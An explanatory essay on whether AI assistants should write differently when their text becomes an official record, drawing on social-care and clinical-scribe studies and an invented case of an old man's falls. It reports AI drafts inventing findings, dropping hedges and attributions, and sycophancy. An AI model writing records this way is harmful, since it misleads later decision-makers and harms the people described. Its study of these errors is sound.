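# Should an AI assistant write differently when its text will become an official record?

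## What makes a text an official record, and how do AI assistants come to write one?

AI assistants are programs built on large language models, which write text in reply to instructions in ordinary language. Social workers, doctors and police officers now use them to draft the notes and reports that their jobs require. Much of this writing describes a person, such as how an old man copes at home or what a patient complained of. An institution files it, and months or years later someone who was not there reads it and makes a decision about that person.

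The same assistants also write a lot of text that nobody keeps, such as a first draft of an email or a summary that someone skims and closes. Whether they should write official records differently from this other text is an open question. Few experiments address it directly, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### What counts as a record

Records managers define a record by its use. In the field's international standard, ISO (2016) defines a record as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in the course of legal duties or business. An organization can manage any set of information as a record, whatever its form, so a paragraph from a chatbot becomes one when a council files it. The US National Archives' *Federal Records Management* guidance gives agencies two reasons to keep a record: it is evidence of what the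 agency did, or it holds valuable information about the people and things the agency dealt with. Both reasons usually apply to a care note, which documents a worker's visit and describes the person visited.

For texts about people, then, a record is a text that an institution keeps and that others later rely on as an account of what happened or what a person is like. The worker who made the visit will forget most of it within months, or change jobs, after which the file serves as the account. This is why ISO asks that a reader be able to trust a record as "a full and accurate representation" of the facts and to depend on it in later dealings. It recommends that records be created at the time or soon afterwards, either by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems routinely used to conduct the transaction. The second option suits a language model less well than a till that logs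 a sale, because the model writes about a visit it took no part in.

A private draft is a text meant only for the person who asked for it, who will change it or throw it away. Records offices also treat drafts as temporary. San Francisco Public Works' *Appendix A*, which defines what the department keeps, classes drafts and working papers as non-records that staff are to destroy once they are no longer needed for the work.

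Whether a text is an official record depends on where it ends up and who will rely on it. If a worker asks an AI assistant for a summary to organize her thoughts before a meeting, that summary is a private draft. It becomes a record if she pastes it unchanged into the case system that afternoon.

### Mr Hale's fall

In an invented case, a support worker visits Mr Hale, who is 81. He says he fell "last week, maybe twice", and a neighbour says he had been drinking. The worker gives both remarks to an AI assistant and asks for a write-up. The assistant writes, "Mr Hale has an alcohol problem and falls frequently."

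This sentence involves four parties. The support worker is the requester, who asks for the text. The model writes it. Mr Hale is the subject, whom the text describes. The later decision-maker is perhaps a manager who allocates hours of home care or a doctor who reviews his medicines. The neighbour is only a source of information and will probably never hear of the note. Mr Hale has the most at stake, but unlike someone who asks a chatbot for help with their own affairs, he is not there to object to a wrong answer and may not know that the exchange happened.

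The worker saw neither a fall nor a drink. All that the worker observed, on the facts given, was two people saying things.

| In the model's sentence | What the worker had | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "falls" | Mr Hale's statement that he fell last week | Reported by the subject |
| "frequently" | "maybe twice", within one week | Inferred by the model |
| "has an alcohol problem" | The neighbour's remark that he had been drinking | Inferred by the model from a third party's report |

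"Has an alcohol problem" is a characterization, meaning wording that assigns a trait, motive or label to a person. The model turned the neighbour's remark about drinking, on an occasion the worker's account doesn't specify, into a lasting condition. It also dropped Mr Hale's "maybe", which was a hedge (a word that lowers the certainty of a statement), and changed perhaps two falls to frequent ones. It left out the attribution as well, so a reader cannot tell that the claim about drinking rests on a neighbour's word, or that the neighbour might have been guessing. Putting the two claims side by side also suggests that Mr Hale falls because he drinks, which nobody said.

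Each half of the sentence is based on something the worker supplied, unlike a crude invention such as a hospital stay that no one mentioned. That makes it easy to approve without checking, especially for a worker who already suspected drinking. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to favour what its user believes or wants over what the evidence supports, is also relevant here. One sentence is not enough to diagnose it, and this worker expressed no opinion, but the model would have had one to agree with if the request had included the words "I think he's drinking again".

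The sentence does little damage in a private draft, because the worker remembers the visit and rewrites it. A manager who opens the file in the spring doesn't have that memory and could reasonably read the sentence as the judgement of a professional who had met the man.

### From conversation to file

Most of the detailed accounts of how AI-written text enters official records come from British social care, where transcription tools have spread quickly. The worker records a conversation, software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary or a completed form. Two speakers described this practice in February 2026 at *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. They were Stephen Morgan, who directs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council, and Oliver Bruff of the Ada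 Lovelace Institute, a research body that had just interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, about these tools.

In Morgan's council, staff use the AI tool Magic Notes for any meeting, from a child protection discussion to a chat with a child about school. The tool drafts a note, which the worker must edit. The worker takes ownership of the note and copies it into Mosaic, the council's case system. First-line managers then check the quality of the records, partly to make sure they are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. That is a reasonable demand on style, but it removes a sign of AI use that a later reader might want. At the same event, Bruff argued that it should be easier for decision-makers to identify the use of AI in care records.

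Morgan likens the tool to "a Dictaphone and a typist", and says the council does not ask it to analyse what it records. The comparison fits the transcript but fits the summary less well, because a typist does not decide which ten minutes of an hour's conversation belong in the file, or whether "had been drinking" amounts to a problem.

*Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a study of one AI scribe in social work, found that workers corrected the tool's errors while re-entering its text into their existing systems, so the clumsy copying step also served as a check. It also found that workers came to treat the recording and the AI's citations to it as an authority against which they compared their own observations. How closely people read before they paste varies widely. Bruff's interviewees described anything from a two-minute skim to a line-by-line comparison with what they remembered.

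The worker then signs the note or saves it under their name, which has much the same effect. ISO counts a record as authentic only if the person who appears to have created it actually did. A note that a model wrote and a worker approved meets that test if approving counts as creating. Councils evidently assume it does, since they hold the worker responsible for the contents.

Care records can be read decades after they are written. Morgan noted that adults who were in care as children come back and ask to see their files, and that what they read is a record of their life as well as of the social work. Courts may also read these records. Bruff said it remains unsettled how much weight a court should give to an AI-generated care record compared with one that a person wrote by hand. The question is pressing because his interviewees had seen errors in AI-generated records.

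### Who knows where the text is going

The operator of an AI product is the organization that builds it on top of a model and writes its system prompt. The system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's first message, and users normally do not see it. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists several purpose-built products in the British public sector, including Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which a government team made for local authorities. The operator of such a product knows what the text is for, so it can include a destination signal in the system prompt. This is an explicit statement to the model that, for example, the note will go into a care file and that people who never met the subject will rely on it. Companies that sell report-writing tools to police forces are in the same position.

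The operator of a general chatbot has to write a system prompt that serves people planning holidays as well as people writing up home visits. If Mr Hale's support worker types two remarks into such a chatbot and pastes the reply into a case system, the operator never learns about the file, and the worker may not mention it in the conversation. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, calls the use of generic tools with transcription features "shadow use". She notes that it is less likely to go through the kind of joint pilot and evaluation that some dedicated providers run with every council they supply.

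The type of product is only a rough guide to whether its text will become a record. A tool built for records also produces notes that nobody will file. Dumfries and Galloway uses Magic Notes for team meetings and staff supervision as well as for notes about families, and some of the social workers in Parker's account used their transcription tool as a notebook while travelling between appointments. Some social care staff use Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, for transcription. An employer can approve it for the whole workforce without anything to distinguish a request for a care note from a request for a memo about parking.

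### How common the practice is

The available figures measure different things, and none gives the number of records. In social care, Parker reports that 85 British local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that more than half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers. But a council that has bought a tool may not use it much. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan made training compulsory for 1,100 staff but left use of the tool optional, and about 300 of them use it regularly. Other councils bar the tools from statutory work, and some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children.

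AI tools appeal to social workers because so much of their work is writing. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2020 estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text: case notes, forms, emails and papers for meetings. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that in a pilot in Swindon, the average time to write up an assessment of an adult's care needs fell from four hours to an hour and a half. Bruff found that councils' own evaluations also focus more on time saved than on the quality of the records, largely because councils buy the tools to cope with a shortage of staff and money. The department announced the pilot's results on November 20, 2026, alongside the first guidance on AI to cover both children's and adults' social care. The guidance applies to England and is non-statutory.

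The best recent figures on AI use in medicine come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February. Of the 1,342 doctors who answered, 28% used AI in their practice to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. The share who used AI to summarize patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%. A note that one model drafted may therefore reach the next doctor through a second model's summary, where a "maybe" could again be lost. In Britain, CARE, a Christian charity, reports that 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a digital healthcare platform, but that figure doesn't measure how many use it.

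### Two questions

The destination may matter, because the worker might have good reason to want something looser in private notes, such as a blunt guess that drink could explain Mr Hale's falls, to follow up on the next visit. In a file, the same guess could stay on his record for years. Still, the sentence about Mr Hale would be a poor summary even in a notebook, which suggests that one careful standard might do for everything.

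If a text's destination should affect how a model writes it, the model needs some indication of that destination. A request for a "write-up" of a home visit is a hint the model could act on. Otherwise, the operator or the worker has to specify the destination.

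## What errors have been found in records that AI drafted?

The sentence about Mr Hale presented a neighbour's remark as a lasting problem and perhaps two falls as frequent falls. Researchers have found the same faults in real AI drafts. They have also found errors that careful wording would not prevent, such as a drug name that the software transcribed incorrectly. Telling a model where its text will end up can affect only what it includes and how it words it, so it would not prevent these transcription errors.

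Most of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The evidence from social care includes interviews and an experiment on summaries, but few counts of errors.

### Five kinds of error

AI drafts sometimes contain invented content, which has no basis in what anyone said. At the CELCIS webinar, Bruff described a social worker whose AI draft reported symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned. The worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. Some inventions fill a gap in the audio. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with a real patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but one scribe's note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin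 is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note could withhold it.

AI-drafted records can omit something a later reader needs. In another of these consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would see a plan without the reason for it. Fox and colleagues found omitted diagnoses in the notes of 22 consultations, all drafted by the same product.

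Sometimes a model infers something that the speakers left open and records it as fact. A patient's "last December" became December 2025 in one note, though nobody had stated the year and the patient's age contradicted it. An ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to arrange with reception was recorded as performed that day. A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. In another case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note said "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place that error in any published scheme for classifying errors, since the clinician did say the words. It fits with the others here because the model treated a passing proposal as a decision.

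When a record loses attribution, the reader can't tell who said or observed what it reports. Two of the three scribes included physical examination findings in their notes on telephone consultations. In one consultation, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible over the phone, but the note still had an examination section, which presented the patient's account of a rash as a doctor's observation. Misattribution also occurs in real clinics. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at a Californian health system to rate drafts of their own notes. One draft attributed a clinician's comment about side effects to the patient, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

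A draft can also get the facts right but change their emphasis or tone. One of Bruff's interviewees called the way a tool referred to children in her care "horrific", and spent a lot of time correcting it. Other drafts gave space to the weather or the family's pets when the worker needed a record of parents' arguments that were distressing a child. In another case, a clinician had named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, but the note that Fox and colleagues examined listed it under the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

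These kinds overlap. The telephone examination is partly an invention, and a summary that omits enough of someone's illnesses has also changed its emphasis.

### What social workers reported

The suicidal ideation case comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study, the fullest account so far of these errors in social care. The Institute conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care. Interviewees also described misspelt names, the names of the wrong people, and what Parker, the Institute's associate director, calls "gibberish" around names. Even the tools' keenest supporters had come across such errors.

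Checking took from minutes to hours, and some workers were so thorough that the tool saved them no time. None of the interviewees thought they had missed errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The Institute may have happened to interview unusually careful people, but it is at least as likely that workers overrate their own checking, since they don't know about the errors they miss.

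Interviews like these are good evidence that serious errors occur and that some reach the file. They also show what an error looks like to the person who has to catch it, which an audit of anonymous notes cannot. But they can't establish how often errors occur, because nobody knows how many records the interviewees had produced, people remember a false report of suicidal thoughts better than a missing detail, and Parker describes the sample as small. Councils' evaluations don't provide an error rate either, because most of them measure time saved. The Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

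Interviews are least useful for finding changes of emphasis. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy. The worker sees only one summary of a person. To notice the bias in a woman's summary, the worker would need to see how the same tool would describe her if she were a man.

### The same notes about a man and a woman

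*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether language models summarize care records differently for men and women. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used 617 descriptions of older people's care needs that social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. A language model made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Four models then summarized both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the paired texts matched in everything but gender, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the models.

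The results depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of the study's measures, while Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Gemma's summaries for men used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. For one pair of identical notes, the man's summary listed treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". For another pair, the man's summary described him as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman's described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

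Summaries from the two older models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, differed less consistently by gender, mostly in which facts they included. BART ended the woman's version of one summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" that it left out of the man's version. T5 wrote "He is fine" about a man and "She was dishevelled" when the same person was described as a woman.

Rickman also checked the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes, and found only 18 invented ones across all four models, so Gemma's differences came mainly from leaving out women's conditions or describing them vaguely. A worker who compared the woman's summary with her notes would find little to correct, because "health complications" is true of someone with delirium and a chest infection. Rickman argues that because councils allocate care by need, such summaries could lead them to give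 women less. This concern is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it because it did not follow any actual decisions.

Rickman tested old models. BART and T5 date from 2019, and the versions of Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, several generations behind those in use now. The results are weak evidence about any current product, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another. For example, Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia. A newer replication would be more useful than further argument over these four models, but *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article from September 2026, still presents Rickman's experiment as the clearest demonstration of the problem. Rickman has published the code, so any operator with a set of case notes could repeat the experiment.

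### When the worker only wants the grammar fixed

A worker could try to avoid these problems by writing the note herself and asking an assistant only to correct the language. The best evidence on this comes from student essays rather than records about people. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

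To measure the changes, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and mostly in the same direction. The shift was smaller when the models were told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits, but it was still considerable.

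One example closely resembles what happened to Mr Hale's "maybe". A student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The examples are more persuasive than the distances, because an embedding responds to style as well as meaning, so a formal rewrite of the same claim will also change it. The experts' comments also dealt with content, which may have led the models to change more than the grammar instruction allowed, although Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments reduced the shift overall. Models don't always make a text more definite. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was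 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model.

Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, a less obvious result that may matter more for records. In an essay, this mostly makes the prose stiffer. But writers of care notes use phrases such as "I saw" and "he told me" to separate observation from report, and an editor that trims them for a more formal style would also remove the attribution. Nobody can tell from essays how often this happens in care notes, but it would be easy to test.

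### How often clinical notes are wrong

Published error rates for AI clinical notes range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted and how strict they were, though the products also differ.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for finding an average of 13.9 transcript errors per consultation, of which 19.5% reached the note. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the team played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes in a quiet room. Four of the scribes produced transcripts, which the team compared with professional ones, counting only differences that could affect the note. The four products varied widely, from about 6 errors to 22. Anderson and colleagues suggest that most errors didn't reach the note because the language model partly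 makes up for poor speech recognition by drawing on what it learned in training.

The notes were graded separately, against a checklist of the key facts in each consultation. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The notes averaged 16.4 errors per consultation, and the transcript figures imply that only about three came from misheard speech. The two counts measure errors differently, and the larger one includes a free product that did much worse than the others. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the errors arose after transcription, when the model drafted the notes.

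Taylor and colleagues used yet another way of counting errors. In a pilot in the summer of 2024, physicians rated 356 AI drafts from their own clinics, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. Another 9.3% had "accidental inclusions", which were things someone did say but that the note included by mistake or credited to the wrong person. About 5% of the notes had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The study counted as an omission anything missing that the physician would have put in the note. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it depends on the physician remembering the missing fact some hours later.

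Fox and colleagues ran the most recent and most elaborate of these audits, on notes that they generated in June and August 2026. An AI model searched 565 notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different companies then reviewed the 5,898 that passed a filter for importance. They were told to reject any finding that they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a scribe with access to the patient's file might have avoided them. A physician on the team checked 21 of the surviving findings and upheld 20, and an outside clinician checked 12 and upheld them all.

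The team then had one of the models review the same proposed errors in 115 of the notes under a looser standard, keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note is filed. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. The two clinicians' judgements tend to support the looser standard, since they also considered all 13 rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors.

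| Study | Who judged | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers with a checklist | Key facts missing or wrong | 26.3% of facts |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with an omission; notes with invented content | 18%; 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict | AI models told to reject doubtful findings | Notes with at least one error | 31.3% |
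| Fox and colleagues, lenient | An AI model told to keep anything worth correcting | The same, in a sample of 115 notes | 96.5% |

The lowest error rates come from counting sentences rather than notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study with ties to the scribe company Tortus, 50 doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from AI notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If the errors were evenly spread, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain an invented sentence at that rate, which is higher than the figure of one note in nine.

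The strict standard also affects which kinds of error appear in the results. Fox and colleagues' panel confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications, but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 4.5% of the proposed cases where a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. A reviewer can settle a fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a sentence needed its "possibly", and a reviewer told to reject anything arguable usually won't count the missing word as an error. An audit limited to provable errors will therefore tend to miss lost hedges, which are among the errors most relevant to Mr Hale.

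All these figures describe drafts before a clinician has corrected them, and notes that people write have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe vendor that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Healthcare Dive reports that in an independent comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, with the widest gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. Some of the recordings used in that comparison were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits involved accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.

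### What knowing the destination could change

Misheard audio is the clearest source of errors that an AI could not fix by writing differently. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes getting the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong. If the transcript contains the wrong drug, telling the model that its note will enter a medical file does not supply the right one. At best, the model might flag the drug for checking because it makes no sense for the patient.

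Some attribution errors also begin when software processes the audio. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, explains that software groups speech by speaker and labels each speaker as clinician, patient or someone else. If a label is wrong, the software can pass on a clinician's question as the patient's statement. A model that drafts from those labels would repeat the error even if it preserved every attribution it received.

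Telling a model that its text will become an official record also seems unlikely to remove a gender difference like Gemma's. The model would receive the same instruction for Mr Smith and Mrs Smith, and nothing in that instruction would show that its descriptions of their needs differed.

Writing differently for the record is more likely to prevent errors where the model had the right information but wrote something more definite. The transcript did contain "last December", the ECG that the patient had yet to arrange, and the fact that the clinician could not examine the rash. When the record's reader was not in the room, the model has a reason to keep the patient's own phrase, make clear who said what, and leave gaps visible. In every identity error that Fox and colleagues confirmed, the scribe had filled in an unknown name or sex rather than flagging it. For the patient with chest pain,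 "allergy status inaudible" would have been a much safer entry.

Telling a model that another doctor will rely on its note could reduce omissions or add to them. The model might include the working diagnosis, but it might also be cautious in the wrong way and leave out the neighbour's remark about Mr Hale instead of attributing it to the neighbour.

None of these studies varied what the model knew about where its text would go, so they can't show how much telling it would help. They do give a reason to expect only a modest benefit. The commercial scribes in these audits are built to write clinical notes, so their operators knew where the text was going and could have told the model, yet the scribes still recorded examinations that never took place.

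## How do labels and hedges in a record affect the person described?

The manager who reads in the spring that Mr Hale "has an alcohol problem" may decide how much help he gets without ever meeting him. Researchers have tested how much such wording matters by giving two versions of the same case to doctors and, more recently, to language models. Most of these experiments use medical notes, and none uses a care file or a note that an AI scribe drafted.

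### The same patient in two notes

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) describes the best-known of these experiments. Mary Catherine Beach, Anna Goddu and their colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors still in training) one of two notes about Mr R, an invented 28-year-old with sickle cell disease who comes to an emergency department in severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical information. In the neutral note, he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, typically needs opioids for them, and has his girlfriend by his side. In the other, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", and his girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token.

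Trainees who read the stigmatizing note thought worse of Mr R than those who read the neutral one, with attitude scores averaging 20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents also chose his pain treatment, and those who read the stigmatizing note treated him less aggressively (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). Even trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing showed both effects.

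The team took the stigmatizing phrases from real records but put about 20 wording changes into one case, so an ordinary note probably has a smaller effect. The design also can't separate the effect of "narcotic dependent" from the effect of mentioning the bus token.

Two later randomized experiments had similar results. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) used recordings of handoffs, the short spoken briefings that doctors give when a shift changes. Each of 169 trainees heard three handoffs, each randomly assigned to be biased or neutral. Attitudes were again worse after the biased versions (22.9 against 25.2). Trainees also remembered less after handoffs that blamed the patient or a parent, with 77% answering a question about the patient's care correctly, against 93% after the neutral versions. One of the blaming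 handoffs described a woman with diabetes who halved her dose because she thought her blood sugar was low "but never actually checked".

Trainees who listed a biased remark among their main takeaways also remembered less of the clinical information. A label may therefore do harm partly by taking up attention. The response rate was only 23%, though, and the trainees heard a spoken briefing, which they couldn't go back over as a manager can with a file.

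The effect was much smaller in the third experiment. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, randomly assigned 366 medical students to read a neutral or stigmatizing account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing one chose less effective treatment, but the wording accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the students' choices. Students who had been taught more about addiction chose better treatment.

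Together these experiments are good evidence that wording is more than a matter of manners and can affect readers' decisions. They are less useful for predicting the size of the effect on Mr Hale, because all the readers were medical trainees making quick decisions about fictional people. A manager allocating home care has more time but may have only the file to go on.

The person described may also read the record. Since April 2021, a US rule has required that patients have immediate access to their electronic notes. Boston University's *Among Pregnant Patients With Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2026) reports on a survey of women with a history of both pregnancy and substance use disorder, which found that stigmatizing language makes them less willing to engage in care. If Mr Hale asked for his file and found the sentence about alcohol, he might tell the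 next worker less about his falls.

### When the next reader is a model

Doctors increasingly use AI to summarize patients' charts, so a model may read a note before any person does. A model doesn't get tired or rushed, so one might hope that it would focus on the facts in the note rather than the adjectives.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), again including Beach, tested this hope on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a widespread pain disorder with no confirming laboratory test. The researchers then replaced words, phrases or sentences with up to 21 stigmatizing ones of three kinds. These examples come from the sickle cell notes. Hydroxyurea is a drug the patient takes regularly for his disease.

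| Kind of language | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what the patient reports | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame for poor health or missed treatment | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | "unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" |
| Maligning the patient's character | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" |

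For each note, the model chose among four treatment plans. For the patient with obesity and a painful knee, these ranged from continuing the current plan to ordering an MRI and referring him to a surgeon. The researchers scored the least intensive plan 0, the middle two 50 and the most intensive 100. They repeated each test with 128 combinations of details such as name, age, gender and race.

All nine models moved towards less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single such sentence shifted decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment most, while blame and maligning reduced it somewhat less. Decisions about fibromyalgia changed most, plausibly because the patient's own account is nearly all the evidence. Mr Hale's falls are similar, since nobody else is known to have seen them.

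Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing any of the patient's demographic details. A current model could therefore pass a test like Rickman's, which changes only the person's gender, and still give worse advice about someone whose earlier notes are unkindly worded.

The models' scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to the patient also fell. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that rates its own "empathy" may only be predicting how a clinician who had read that note would answer.

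Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies, each on the model that had done worst for that condition. Letting the model reason at length before deciding reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing sentences grew. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning. The rewriting instructions defined blame, doubt and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing.

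The researchers conclude that models struggle to spot language that still influences them. That may be part of the explanation, but George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) reports that models show promise at finding stigmatizing language in clinical notes, though their accuracy depends heavily on model size, settings, the prompt and the type of note.

Another, simpler explanation is that the stigmatizing version of the sickle cell note leaves out a fact, although Huang and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in framing. In the neutral version, the patient has moved house and must wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop, and "because of this" he had difficulty getting to an appointment. The stigmatizing version includes the journey but records only that he "no-showed", without connecting the two. A model that isn't allowed to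 add information can soften "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it can't restore the reason. If this happens often, the time to prevent it is when an assistant drafts the note and still has the transcript.

### Recorded decisions and framing

Two other recent experiments, on related tasks rather than records about people, help explain how a written conclusion can influence a model that also has the facts.

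Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, together with the written policy and three similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund on a holiday rental because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. When the past cases were marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund six times out of six. When the researchers changed only those recorded decisions to "approve", the model granted the refund all six times.

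Across 65 requests, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, though less strongly. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, so this weakness may be fading in the largest models. However, a council might not pay for one of them to sort its case notes.

The past cases still influenced the models after the recorded decisions were removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests, by 13 to 41 points, when the unlabelled cases beside them were strong than when they were weak. For example, a complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water looks minor next to one about a rental with no water at all.

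The experiment used other customers' cases, not earlier judgements about the same customer, so it doesn't show how "has an alcohol problem" would affect a later decision about Mr Hale. It does suggest that if a council used a tool that looked up similar clients to help allocate care, a wrong conclusion in Mr Hale's file could affect another client's care hours.

Wording can also change a decision when it carries no judgement. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 invented situations in health, finance, education and careers, and law. Each question gave the odds either as a chance of success, such as 60%, or as the matching chance of failure, 40%. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons.

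That figure sounds worse than it is, because only 0.63% of comparisons went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Every other change was into or out of "uncertain". In the most common change, the model answered "uncertain" when it was given the chance of success and "no" when it was given the chance of failure. But the difference between "uncertain" and "no" can matter a good deal to someone waiting for a decision. A reader who is uncertain about Mr Hale might telephone him, but probably won't after deciding "no".

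### Three things called hedging

People use "hedging" for three different things, and each affects the person described differently. Whether an assistant should hedge more when writing for a file therefore depends on which kind is meant.

A hedge, in the strict sense, expresses uncertainty about a fact, as in "possibly two falls". Attribution identifies the source of a claim, as in "he said he fell", but leaves open how likely the claim is. A writer can also cast doubt on the speaker, as in "he claims he fell". Researchers call words such as "claims", "insists" and "allegedly" doubt markers when a writer uses them to question whether someone is telling the truth.

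From Mr Hale's "last week, maybe twice" and the neighbour's remark about drinking, an assistant could write any of the following.

| What it adds | The write-up | What a later reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "Mr Hale possibly fell twice last week and may have been drinking." | Somebody is unsure, but it isn't clear who, or whether the worker saw signs of drink. |
| Attribution | "Mr Hale said he fell last week, 'maybe twice'. A neighbour said he had been drinking." | He reports at least one fall, so his risk of falling needs checking. The drinking is second-hand, and someone should ask him about it. |
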